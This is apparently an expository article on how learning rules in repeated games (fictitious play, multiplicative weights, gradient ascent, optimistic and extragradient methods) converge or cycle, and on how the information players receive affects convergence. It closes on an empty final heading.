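# Learning dynamics in repeated games: how what the players know affects convergence

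## Games, learning rules and levels of information

Learning in repeated games is the study of how two or more players adjust their behaviour when they face the same strategic situation many times. The players may be firms that set prices, people in a laboratory or computer programs. Each follows a learning rule, a fixed procedure for turning what it has observed into its next strategy. The strategies may converge, cycle forever, or move so irregularly that nobody could predict them far ahead. The game and the learning rule both influence which of these happens. What each player knows may influence it too, though it is hard to determine how much.

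Economists were the first to study the subject. George Brown proposed fictitious play, the classic learning rule, in 1951, and Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, recount that Julia Robinson proved its convergence for an important class of games that same year. Economists also developed most of the equilibrium concepts and regularly asked what a player could plausibly know. AI researchers brought reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error algorithms for a single learner, and ran several such learners side by side. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, trace how the field then borrowed equations from evolutionary biology to explain the results. Statistical physics, the science of systems with many interacting parts, contributed tools for studying instability and chaos. Yuzuru Sato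 and colleagues found chaos in a simple game in 2002, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, cites them in arguing that several learners together form a dynamical system and should be analysed with the mathematics of such systems.

### Three payoff matrices

A game in matrix form has a set of players and, for each player, a finite list of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A two-player game can be written as a table. One player, Row, picks a row while the other, Column, picks a column, and the cell where they meet holds Row's payoff followed by Column's.

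In the prisoner's dilemma each player cooperates or defects:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match and Column wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Rock-paper-scissors follows the playground rules:

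| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are zero-sum games, since one player's gain is always the other's loss. The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game because some outcomes are better than others for both players.

A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the player's actions. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A player's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs in the cells, weighted by the probability of each cell. If Row cooperates with probability 0.5 and Column with probability 0.25, the probabilities in the prisoner's dilemma are 0.125 for mutual cooperation, 0.375 for only Row cooperating, 0.125 for only Column cooperating and 0.375 for mutual defection.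 Row's expected payoff is 1.375 and Column's is 2.625.

In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff matrix, called the stage game, every time. In each round they act at the same time, receive their payoffs, observe some information, and revise their strategies.

### Equilibrium and regret

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting against both a cooperator (5 rather than 3) and a defector (1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every outcome the loser would rather have shown the other side. In its only equilibrium, both players show Heads half the time. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose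 each action a third of the time. In zero-sum games, exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

Correlated equilibrium drops the assumption that the players randomise separately. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution that both players know and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player expects to gain by disobeying when the other obeys. Garrido-Merchán applies this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each earns 6. If only one swerves, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7. If neither swerves, both earn 0. The mediator picks "both swerve" with probability one half and each of the two outcomes in which only one driver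 swerves with probability one quarter. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and earns 7 by obeying or 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability two thirds, and expects 14/3 from either action, so has nothing to gain by disobeying. The expected joint payoff is 10.5, compared with at most 9.33 in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

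Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium. It requires only that no player can gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the mediator's recommendation. Suppose the mediator in rock-paper-scissors always recommends the same action to both players, choosing each of the three a third of the time. If both players follow the recommendations, they always tie and earn 0. A player who committed to any one action would face all three equally often and also earn 0 on average, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play Rock knows that the other player was told the same and would gain by switching to Paper.

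In a quantal response equilibrium each player chooses better actions more often, but not always, given what the others do. The usual formula for the probability of action $a$ is

$$x_i(a) = \frac{e^{u_i(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{u_i(b)/\tau}},$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the expected payoff of $a$ against the others' strategies and $\tau$ is the exploration temperature, the number that sets how often a player tries actions it rates as worse. Equilibrium means that the formula holds for every player at once. Take a zero-sum game in which Row's payoffs are 2 and −1 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. At the Nash equilibrium each player picks its first action with probability 0.4. At temperature 1 Garrido-Merchán's figures are 0.489 for Row and 0.391 for Column, and at temperature 0.05 they are 0.404 and 0.396. A learner that never stops exploring therefore has a different resting place from one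 that does, and its distance from the Nash equilibrium is no sign that it failed to learn.

Regret measures a history of play. It is the gap between what a player earned and what its best fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the others:

$$R_i(T) = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(b, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \right],$$

with $a^t$ for everyone's actions in round $t$ and $a_{-i}^t$ for those of the players other than $i$. Say that Column shows Heads, Heads, Tails, Heads in matching pennies while Row shows Heads, Tails, Heads, Tails. Row wins once and loses three times, for a total of −2. Heads throughout would have earned +2, so Row's regret is 4. A no-regret rule is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the others do. If every player uses such a rule, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Correlated equilibrium needs a finer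 measure, internal regret, which compares the record with one in which the player had replaced every use of one particular action by another. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, reviews rules that drive internal regret to zero in every finite game. No comparable guarantee exists for Nash equilibrium.

### What enters a player's history

Talebi represents what player $i$ knows after $t$ rounds by an observation history $o_i^t$. A learning rule maps $o_i^{t-1}$ to the player's mixed strategy for round $t$, and levels of information differ only in what the history contains.

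| Level | Contents of the history | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | What every one of the player's actions would have earned, in each round | $\{u_i(b, a_{-i}^s) \text{ for all } b\}_{s \le t}$ |
| Uncoupled | The player's own payoff function and everybody's past moves | $u_i,\ \{a^s\}_{s \le t}$ |
| Payoff-only | The player's own past actions and the rewards they earned | $\{a_i^s,\ u_i(a^s)\}_{s \le t}$ |

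For example, Row plays Rock and Column plays Paper in a round of rock-paper-scissors. With full feedback, Row learns that Rock earned −1, that Paper would have earned 0 and that Scissors would have earned 1. An uncoupled player sees that Column played Paper and can work out the same three payoffs. A payoff-only player learns only that it earned −1. It may not know that Paper exists. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018) point out in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* that it may not even know that it is playing a game.

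The table's ordering of the levels depends on how full feedback is defined. An uncoupled player can always reconstruct full feedback for the moves it saw. But some theorists define full feedback as the expected payoff of each action against the others' mixed strategies, which observed moves reveal only gradually. *Accelerated regularized learning in finite N-person games* (2024) distinguishes the two definitions. The meaning of "uncoupled" also varies. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, who proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain broad kind reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, let a player see the others' play. Machine-learning papers often use the term for players who cannot, which is the payoff-only level here. That level is also called "completely uncoupled" or "bandit feedback".

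Payoff-only learning is the natural model for many economic settings. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) gives the example of an advertiser who buys one slot and has no obvious way to find out what a different slot would have brought in. The standard way to estimate the payoffs of all the actions is to divide the reward received by the probability of the action that earned it and to enter zero for the other actions. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy in any single round. For example, an action that the player takes one time in ten and that earns 1 counts as 10 on the rounds when the player takes it and as 0 on the rest, which averages to 1.

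### Memory, the state of the world and the other player's rule

Players with the same feedback can still differ in how much of it they use. A rule has $R$-recall if it conditions only on the last $R$ rounds, and it is stationary if it does not depend on the round number. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, call rules that are uncoupled, stationary and limited to the last round "simple adaptive" dynamics, after Hart and Mas-Colell. Long recall does not necessarily require much storage, since a running average depends on every past round but takes only a few numbers to store.

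Memory also changes which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose a payoff one round later counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of a payoff now, and both players of the prisoner's dilemma use grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns $3/(1-\gamma)$ in total, while one who defects earns 5 in that round and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when $\gamma$ is at least one half. At $\gamma = 0.6$, for example, cooperating earns 7.5 and defecting 6.5, while at $\gamma = 0.4$ they earn 5.0 and 5.67. Players who cannot remember the last round cannot use grim trigger, so they do not have this equilibrium however patient they are.

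A game may also have a state, such as the level of demand in a market. In a stochastic game, the payoffs depend on both the state and the players' actions, and so do the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. Players may see all, part or none of the state, regardless of what they see of one another. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) studies players who observe a common state, such as a slowly adjusting market price, but know nothing about their rivals, so each mistakes the rivals' influence for random noise. They can still converge to equilibrium, but in simulations where the equilibrium was not globally stable, their play could oscillate persistently. Since the convergence rate in these games can depend on the stability of an idealised best-reply process, the oscillation seems to come at least partly from the game itself.

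Finally, a player may know something about how the other learns. Li, Zhao and Zhu (2022), in *The role of information structures in game-theoretic multi-agent learning*, sort algorithms by the kind of opponent each one assumes, from an opponent who never changes to one who reasons in turn about the learner. Such knowledge can raise a player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat repeats whatever the other player did last. Against an opponent known to use it, the game becomes a small planning problem with two states, one in which the opponent will cooperate next and one in which it will defect. At $\gamma = 0.6$ the best plan is to alternate, defecting and then cooperating, for a total of 7.81, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation and 6.5 for steady defection. But Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that a learner with strictly more information can do worse, which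 they call the information paradox.

### What it means to converge

Last-iterate convergence means that the players' current strategies settle down. Time-average convergence means only that the average of past play settles down, while current strategies may keep changing. Convergence of the empirical distribution means that the frequency of each combination of actions, or cell of the matrix, settles down.

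Matching pennies separates the first of these from the others. Suppose the players take turns revising, each switching to the best reply to the other's current action. At Heads–Heads, Column is losing and switches to Tails. Row is then losing and switches to Tails, after which Column and then Row return to Heads, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle, each player shows Heads half the time and each cell comes up a quarter of the time, as in Nash equilibrium. Yet neither player ever uses the equilibrium strategy, and an opponent who could see a player's current action would always beat it. Average payoffs don't reveal the cycling, because they are zero over each cycle.

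Each player's average play can also match a Nash equilibrium when the players' joint play does not. In the rock-paper-scissors example with the mediator, each player chooses each move a third of the time, as at the Nash equilibrium, but both always choose the same move. No-regret guarantees do not rule out this kind of outcome. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) stresses that these guarantees concern play in a time-averaged, correlated sense, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that learning does not in general converge quickly to independent randomisation.

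Strategies that never settle may follow closed orbits, approach a limit cycle or move chaotically. On a closed orbit, they return to their starting point and repeat. Such orbits often come in families, one inside another, and a small push moves the players onto a neighbouring orbit, where they stay. Noise can therefore carry them from orbit to orbit. A limit cycle is a closed loop that attracts nearby paths, so play returns to it after a small push. Writers often use "limit cycle" for any closed loop, but the two kinds respond differently to noise. In chaos, the path never repeats, and two runs that start almost identically soon become very different, even though the rule contains no randomness.

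What players observe affects at least the speed of last-iterate convergence. For payoff-only players in zero-sum games, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that if the strategies in use must themselves converge, no method can guarantee that exploitability falls faster than about $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds. The rate for average strategies is $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, exploitability after ten thousand rounds would be 0.1 at the first rate and 0.01 at the second. In the games used for the proof, all of one player's actions earn the same once the other reaches its equilibrium strategy. So the closer one player gets to equilibrium, the less the other can learn from its rewards about which action to favour. Seeing the opponent's moves would remove the gap between the two rates, because a player could then estimate the payoff matrix cell by cell.

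### Learning among learners

Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates the value of each action in each state and moves the estimate slightly towards each new result. A single learner using it in a fixed environment provably finds the best policy if it tries every action in every state often enough and makes its updates smaller over time. The proof assumes that the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property) and do not change.

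An independent learner runs its own learning rule and treats the other players as part of its environment. If the others hold their strategies fixed, this is correct and the guarantee holds. If they also learn, the environment changes. Suppose Column shows Heads 70 per cent of the time in matching pennies. Heads is then worth 0.4 to Row, who plays it more often. Column responds by cutting Heads to 30 per cent, which makes Heads worth −0.4 to Row. Row's running average of the value of Heads over the two periods is about 0. That would be correct if Column played Heads half the time, but it is wrong for both of the strategies Column has used.

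A more basic problem is that the players may have no shared quantity to improve. A lone learner that follows its gradient, the direction in which its payoff rises fastest, is improving a fixed function. With two players, each one's step changes how the other's payoff depends on its own action, and only special classes of games have a single quantity that rises whenever either player improves its own payoff. More information about one's own payoffs does not solve this problem. Bravo and colleagues note that no-regret learning can cycle even when every player knows its gradient perfectly.

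### Small steps and differential equations

Players draw their actions at random, so learning is a random process, which is hard to analyse in several dimensions. The standard approach is to let the learning steps become very small. Cross learning, a payoff-only rule for payoffs between 0 and 1, illustrates this approach. A player who takes action $a$ and earns $u$ raises its probability $x(a)$ by $\alpha u(1 - x(a))$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and lowers the probability $x(b)$ of every other action $b$ by $\alpha u\,x(b)$.

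Now average over the player's own randomness. The probability $x(a)$ goes up when the player takes $a$, which happens with probability $x(a)$, and goes down when the player takes anything else. Adding up the cases gives an expected change of

$$\alpha\, x(a)\,\left[u(a) - \bar{u}\right],$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected payoff of $a$ and $\bar{u}$ is the player's average payoff. With two equally likely actions worth 0.8 and 0.2, the better one gains $0.15\alpha$ per round on average. Over $1/\alpha$ rounds these expected changes add up to a movement of ordinary size, while the random deviations largely cancel and leave an error of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$: about 0.1 for a step of 0.01, and about 0.01 for a step of 0.0001. As the step shrinks, the jagged path closes in on the smooth solution of a differential equation, here the replicator equation, in which an action's probability grows at the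 rate by which its payoff exceeds the player's average.

This result is a little surprising because the equation contains the payoff of every action, while a player who uses Cross learning sees only one payoff per round. With small enough steps, the effect of the missing information averages out. Experiments in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) suggest the same for a related family of rules. Over ten thousand rounds of small games, payoff-only feedback made learning noisier and slower but did not perceptibly change where it ended up.

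The limit holds only over a fixed stretch of time, however, and long-run behaviour can differ. Ozdaglar and colleagues warn that convergence of the smooth flow does not in general carry over to the step-by-step rule. For example, consider a zero-sum game in which one player picks a number $x$ and earns $xy$, the other picks a number $y$ and earns $-xy$, and each repeatedly moves its number along the gradient of its own payoff. In the small-step limit, the pair $(x, y)$ circles the equilibrium $(0, 0)$ at a constant distance. With steps of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by about 1.005, so a pair that starts at $(1, 1)$ moves from a distance of 1.41 to 3.83 in two hundred steps. With steps of 0.01, the distance reaches only 1.56 over the same stretch of time, but it keeps growing for as long as the players keep learning.

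## Matching pennies when players see the payoff of every action

With full feedback in the stronger of its two senses, each player of matching pennies learns after every round what Heads and Tails would earn on average against the other's current mixed strategy. Neither has to explore or estimate anything from noisy rewards, so if play still fails to settle, the reason can't be that the players don't know their own payoffs.

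Suppose Row plays Heads with probability $p$ and Column plays Heads with probability $q$. Row's expected payoff is $2q-1$ from Heads and $1-2q$ from Tails. Column's is $1-2p$ from Heads and $2p-1$ from Tails.

### Two learning rules

Multiplicative weights, the standard no-regret rule, multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its payoff and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

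$$x_{t+1}(a) = \frac{x_t(a)\,e^{\eta u_t(a)}}{\sum_b x_t(b)\,e^{\eta u_t(b)}},$$

where $u_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ in round $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. If Column shows Heads 70 per cent of the time, Heads earns Row 0.4 and Tails −0.4. With $\eta = 0.1$ the odds of Heads against Tails rise by a factor of $e^{0.08}$, or 1.083, which takes Row from an even mix to 52 per cent Heads. A player who starts from an even mix and applies the rule repeatedly is using the formula for quantal response, except that each action's total past payoff replaces its current payoff and $1/\eta$ plays the part of the exploration temperature.

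Gradient ascent updates the probabilities directly. Row's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which has slope $2(2q-1)$ in $p$, so Row changes $p$ by a small multiple of that slope, keeping $p$ between 0 and 1. With $x = 2p-1$ and $y = 2q-1$, Row's expected payoff is $xy$ and Column's is $-xy$. This is the game of two numbers from the end of the last section, with $x$ and $y$ restricted to values between −1 and 1.

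### The replicator equation and its conserved quantity

For a small step, $e^{\eta u}$ is close to $1 + \eta u$. The numerator of the multiplicative weights formula becomes $x(a)(1+\eta u(a))$ and the denominator becomes $1 + \eta\bar{u}$, where $\bar u$ is the player's average payoff. Dividing and dropping terms in $\eta^2$ gives

$$x_{t+1}(a) - x_t(a) \approx \eta\, x_t(a)\,[u_t(a) - \bar{u}_t].$$

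Divide by $\eta$, let it shrink to zero, and the result is the replicator equation, $\dot{x}(a) = x(a)[u(a) - \bar u]$, where the dot means rate of change. Cross learning led to the same equation, although its users see one payoff per round instead of all of them. In matching pennies it becomes

$$\dot p = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \dot q = -2q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

To see where these equations lead we need a distance from equilibrium. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance from an equilibrium strategy $x^*$ to a strategy $x$ is $\sum_a x^*(a)\ln(x^*(a)/x(a))$. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as $x$ abandons an action that $x^*$ uses. With both equilibrium strategies at one half, the sum of the two players' distances is

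$$D = -\tfrac12 \ln\big(4p(1-p)\big) - \tfrac12 \ln\big(4q(1-q)\big).$$

Differentiating the first term gives $\frac{2p-1}{2p(1-p)}\,\dot p$, and substituting for $\dot p$ turns this into $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. The same steps give $-(2p-1)(2q-1)$ for the second term. The two derivatives cancel, so $D$ is constant.

The cancellation doesn't depend on matching pennies. In any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, meaning one that uses every action, Row's distance changes at the rate

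$$-\sum_a x^*(a)\,\frac{\dot x(a)}{x(a)} = u_1(x,y) - u_1(x^*, y),$$

and Column's at the rate $u_2(x,y) - u_2(x,y^*)$. The payoffs $u_1(x,y)$ and $u_2(x,y)$ sum to zero. Against an interior equilibrium strategy every reply earns the same, so $u_1(x^*,y)$ is the value of the game and $u_2(x,y^*)$ is minus that value. These cancel too.

A path that keeps $D$ constant and starts away from equilibrium can't approach equilibrium. In matching pennies the curves of constant $D$ are closed loops around the centre, so the players' strategies circle it for ever. If Row starts at 75 per cent Heads and Column at 50, each player's probability of Heads will swing between 25 and 75 per cent.

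With more actions, the path need not be a simple loop. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* proves that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof tracks the differences between the total payoffs of a player's actions. A player's payoff for each action depends only on what the others do, so the flow preserves volume in the space of these differences, and a set of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. The conserved quantity keeps the differences bounded, and Poincaré proved in 1890 that almost every path of a bounded, volume-preserving flow returns in this way. The result covers a family of rules that includes a relative of gradient ascent, and the two players can use different rules. If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among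 the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is in pure strategies. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) extends the conservation law, with a weight on each player's distance, to zero-sum games whose payoffs change with play.

Meanwhile, the players are learning very well by the usual measure, regret. In continuous time, a player who starts from an even mix of two actions has average regret of at most $\ln 2 / t$ up to time $t$, whatever the opponent does. At time 100 this bound is about 0.007.

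### What finite steps do

Gradient steps of finite size drift outwards on the game $xy$, as the last section's run showed. A step takes $(x,y)$ to $(x+\eta y,\ y-\eta x)$, whose squared distance from the origin is $(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$ because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which at $\eta = 0.1$ is $\sqrt{1.01}$, or 1.00499. In matching pennies with this step size, a pair that starts at a distance of 0.1 passes distance 1 after 463 rounds and then runs into the edge of the square.

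Multiplicative weights moves outwards as well, and the proof takes a few lines. Let $X = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $Y = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ be the players' log-odds of showing Heads. The rule becomes

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + 2\eta(2q_t-1), \qquad Y_{t+1} = Y_t - 2\eta(2p_t-1),$$

and Row's KL distance, written in terms of $X$, is $\ln\cosh(X/2)$, a curve whose slope is $(2p-1)/2$. Multiply each player's slope by its step and add: the total is zero, as in continuous time. But the curve bends upwards and lies above its tangent lines, so the true change is positive in every round that doesn't start at equilibrium. For small steps it is about $\frac12\eta^2 V$, where $V$ is the variance of Row's payoffs under its own mix plus the variance of Column's under its own.

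The run below is an extreme example of this in rock-paper-scissors. Both players use multiplicative weights with a step size of 1 and start from the same mix, so their mixes stay identical. The last column shows how much an opponent who knew a player's current mix could earn per round against that player.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Summed KL distance | Gain for a knowing opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
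| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.605 | 0.261 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.258 | 0.053 | 0.689 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 0.832 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.046 | 0.931 | 0.023 | 2.42 | 0.89 |

The action with the largest share changes from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, and that share grows with each change. This happens with a step size of 1, which is large. With a step size of 0.1, play still drifts away from the centre, but much more slowly. Near the centre, a small displacement takes about 417 rounds, or almost four cycles, to double.

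This is how the rule behaves in general, and it doesn't depend on unlucky draws. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) recounts earlier proofs that multiplicative weights goes to the boundary of the strategy space in zero-sum games and fluctuates there erratically, even when the only equilibrium is fully mixed. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that players who update on sampled actions instead of exact probabilities also head for the boundary. Once they have left any given central region, their expected time to return to it is infinite. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) shows that in generalised rock-paper-scissors, some of a small cloud of starting points must leave the middle even if the steps shrink over time. It also proves that this setting is chaotic.

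### Why the average still reaches equilibrium

In zero-sum games, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium, even if their current strategies keep swinging widely. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be Row's and Column's average strategies over $T$ rounds. Each player's regret per round is what its best fixed action would earn against the other's average strategy, minus what the player earned on average. When the two regrets are added, the players' earnings cancel because the game is zero-sum. The sum is therefore what Row could earn by a best reply to $\bar y$ plus what Column could earn by a best reply to $\bar x$, which is the exploitability of $(\bar x, \bar y)$. So if both regrets per round shrink to zero, so does the exploitability of the average strategies.

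In the rock-paper-scissors run, the average mix over the first twenty rounds is 0.395 Rock, 0.333 Paper and 0.272 Scissors. A best reply to this average earns 0.12 per round, while a best reply to the mix the players are about to use earns 0.89. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and $d$ actions, the usual guarantee with a fixed step size $\eta$ is that regret per round after $T$ rounds is at most $\frac{\ln d}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{2}$. This bound doesn't fall to zero, because the second term goes away only if the steps shrink as play goes on.

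Someone who only wants to solve a game can run the rule and keep just the average of the strategies. The average is less useful to a player who has to act now. Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*, plotted several reinforcement learning rules in matching pennies and found the same pattern, with current strategies circling and average strategies approaching the equilibrium. They point out that the average is awkward to compute when a neural network represents the strategy, because doing so may require storing a lot of past data.

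In general-sum games the argument breaks at the step where the earnings cancel. The record of joint play still approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but that set can include play that uses only strictly dominated actions. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and each earns 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Each player also has an improved version of both actions, which counts as the same side and earns 0.1 more whatever the other player does, so the plain actions are strictly dominated. Now suppose a mediator tells both players to use plain left half the time and plain right the other half. Each earns 1. A player who committed to either improved action would earn 1.1 half the time and 0.1 the other half, an average of 0.6. Neither player gains by committing to one action, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. *Cycles in adversarial regularized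 learning* cites a general construction of this kind by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk. The regret guarantee alone does not exclude this outcome, but multiplicative weights wouldn't end up there, because the odds of a plain action against its improved version shrink by the same factor every round.

### Looking one step ahead

Ordinary gradient steps spiral outwards because each player uses the payoffs at the point it is leaving, while the other player moves in the same round. If both could use the payoffs at the point where they will land, they would spiral inwards instead. On the game $xy$ with a step of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium would be multiplied by $1/1.00499$, or 0.99504, each round. No player can do this exactly, since the landing point depends on what the other does in the same round.

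The extragradient method approximates the proximal point method. Both players take a trial step, observe their payoffs there, then return to their starting point and use those payoffs to take the real step. On the game $xy$, this takes $(x, y)$ to $(x + \eta y - \eta^2 x,\ y - \eta x - \eta^2 y)$, which multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ by $(1-\eta^2)^2 + \eta^2 = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. At $\eta = 0.1$ this factor is 0.9901, so each update multiplies the distance by 0.99504. Starting from $(1,1)$, 200 updates reduce the distance from 1.41 to 0.52, whereas plain gradient steps increase it to 3.83.

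Optimistic rules get nearly the same effect from one look at the payoffs per round. They guess that payoffs will change next time by as much as they changed last time, so they step along $2u_t - u_{t-1}$ instead of $u_t$. For multiplicative weights this amounts to adding up past payoffs as usual and counting the most recent one twice. On the game $xy$, for steps of up to one half, each round eventually multiplies the distance by

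$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}},$$

which is 0.99494 at a step of 0.1. An extragradient update needs two observations to do what an optimistic update does with one, so optimism is about twice as fast per observation. Close to the centre of matching pennies these factors hold for multiplicative weights too, since there its log-odds move just as $x$ and $y$ do.

Neither correction requires a player to know the other's payoffs, strategy or learning rule. An optimistic player needs to know its own payoff for every action against the other's mixed strategy, and to remember those payoffs from the previous round. An extragradient player also needs the opponent to play its trial strategy, so that the player can observe the payoffs against it. In practice this takes two rounds of play for each update. Both kinds of player have the same information as the players that circle, but use it differently.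 However, the calculations assume that both players correct in the same way.

### How fast the current strategies can converge

The exploitability of the optimistic gradient rule falls exponentially on every zero-sum matrix game, at a rate that depends on the game, but the best bound for this rule across all such games is of order $1/\sqrt T$. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) survey these bounds and add a better one in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*.

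| Rule, with full feedback in zero-sum games | Bound on the exploitability of the strategies in use after $T$ rounds, for all games with $d$ actions |
|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, gradient ascent | None: the strategies need not converge |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | None: convergence can be arbitrarily slow |
| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | Order $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Accelerated optimistic gradient | Order $1/T$, times a power of $d$ |
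| Cai and colleagues' averaging method | Order $\log d / T$ |

No method that uses only gradients can improve on the dependence on $T$ in the last two rows. Fiegel and colleagues proved that players who see only their own rewards are limited to a slower rate of $T^{-1/4}$.

In Cai and colleagues' method, each player runs optimistic multiplicative weights privately and, in the actual game, plays the running average of the resulting strategies, so the average strategy becomes the current one. To update its private strategy, a player needs to know what its actions would have earned against the other player's private strategies, rather than against the averages actually played. It can work this out from the payoffs it sees because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. For example, if Column's private strategies in the first two rounds are 70 and 30 per cent Heads, Column actually plays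 70 per cent and then the average, 50 per cent. Row sees Heads earn 0.4 and then 0. Twice the second payoff minus the first is −0.4, which is what Heads earns against 30 per cent. This works only if the other player is averaging too. Against one who isn't, a player can track its regret and switch to an ordinary no-regret rule if the regret grows larger than the method allows.

Optimistic multiplicative weights does surprisingly poorly in the table for a rule so close to the others. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Its authors proved that, for small enough steps and in games with a unique interior equilibrium, the summed KL distance falls in every round. To leading order it falls by $\frac12\eta^2V$, the same variance term by which it rises under ordinary multiplicative weights. But $V$ can be tiny far from equilibrium.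 A player who shows Heads 99 per cent of the time has only a twenty-fifth of the payoff variance of one who plays an even mix, so if both players are near a corner they make almost no progress. Paths spend more time near corners when the equilibrium is itself near one. If $\delta$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the speed of convergence falls off roughly as $e^{-1/\delta}$, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that no better analysis could remove this dependence.

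How bad that is depends on how we measure distance from equilibrium. For any number of rounds $T$, there is a two-by-two game in which optimistic multiplicative weights, started from even mixes, stays at a total variation distance of at least one third from equilibrium in all $T$ rounds. Total variation distance here is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, added over the two players. But in any two-by-two game with an interior equilibrium, the algorithm's best round has exploitability of at most about $1/\sqrt T$. Both results can hold because, in the hard games, a player can be far from the equilibrium mix and lose very little.

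The step size also has an upper limit. In the formula for the game $xy$, the distance shrinks fastest at a step of $1/2$, by a factor of $1/\sqrt2$ per round, and a similar calculation for larger steps shows that convergence fails above $1/\sqrt3$, about 0.577. Li and Huang (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, found the same two step sizes for a different rule. Regret matching, the method behind the strongest poker programs, plays each action in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used it. It has no step size to choose, but its current strategies can cycle. Li and Huang studied an optimistic version whose effective step is set by the length of the player's regret vector. They proved that this length settles at a finite value in every matrix game. If the step settles below $1/\sqrt3$, in units set by the payoff matrix,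 the strategies converge exponentially once they are near a suitable equilibrium. When the players take turns to update, the limit rises to $2/3$ and small steps work about twice as fast. In tests on 240 random games, the step settled below the limit without tuning in all 163 that had a unique mixed equilibrium of the required kind, and the median speed was 0.72 times that of a hand-tuned optimistic gradient rule.

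### Games in which one quantity always rises

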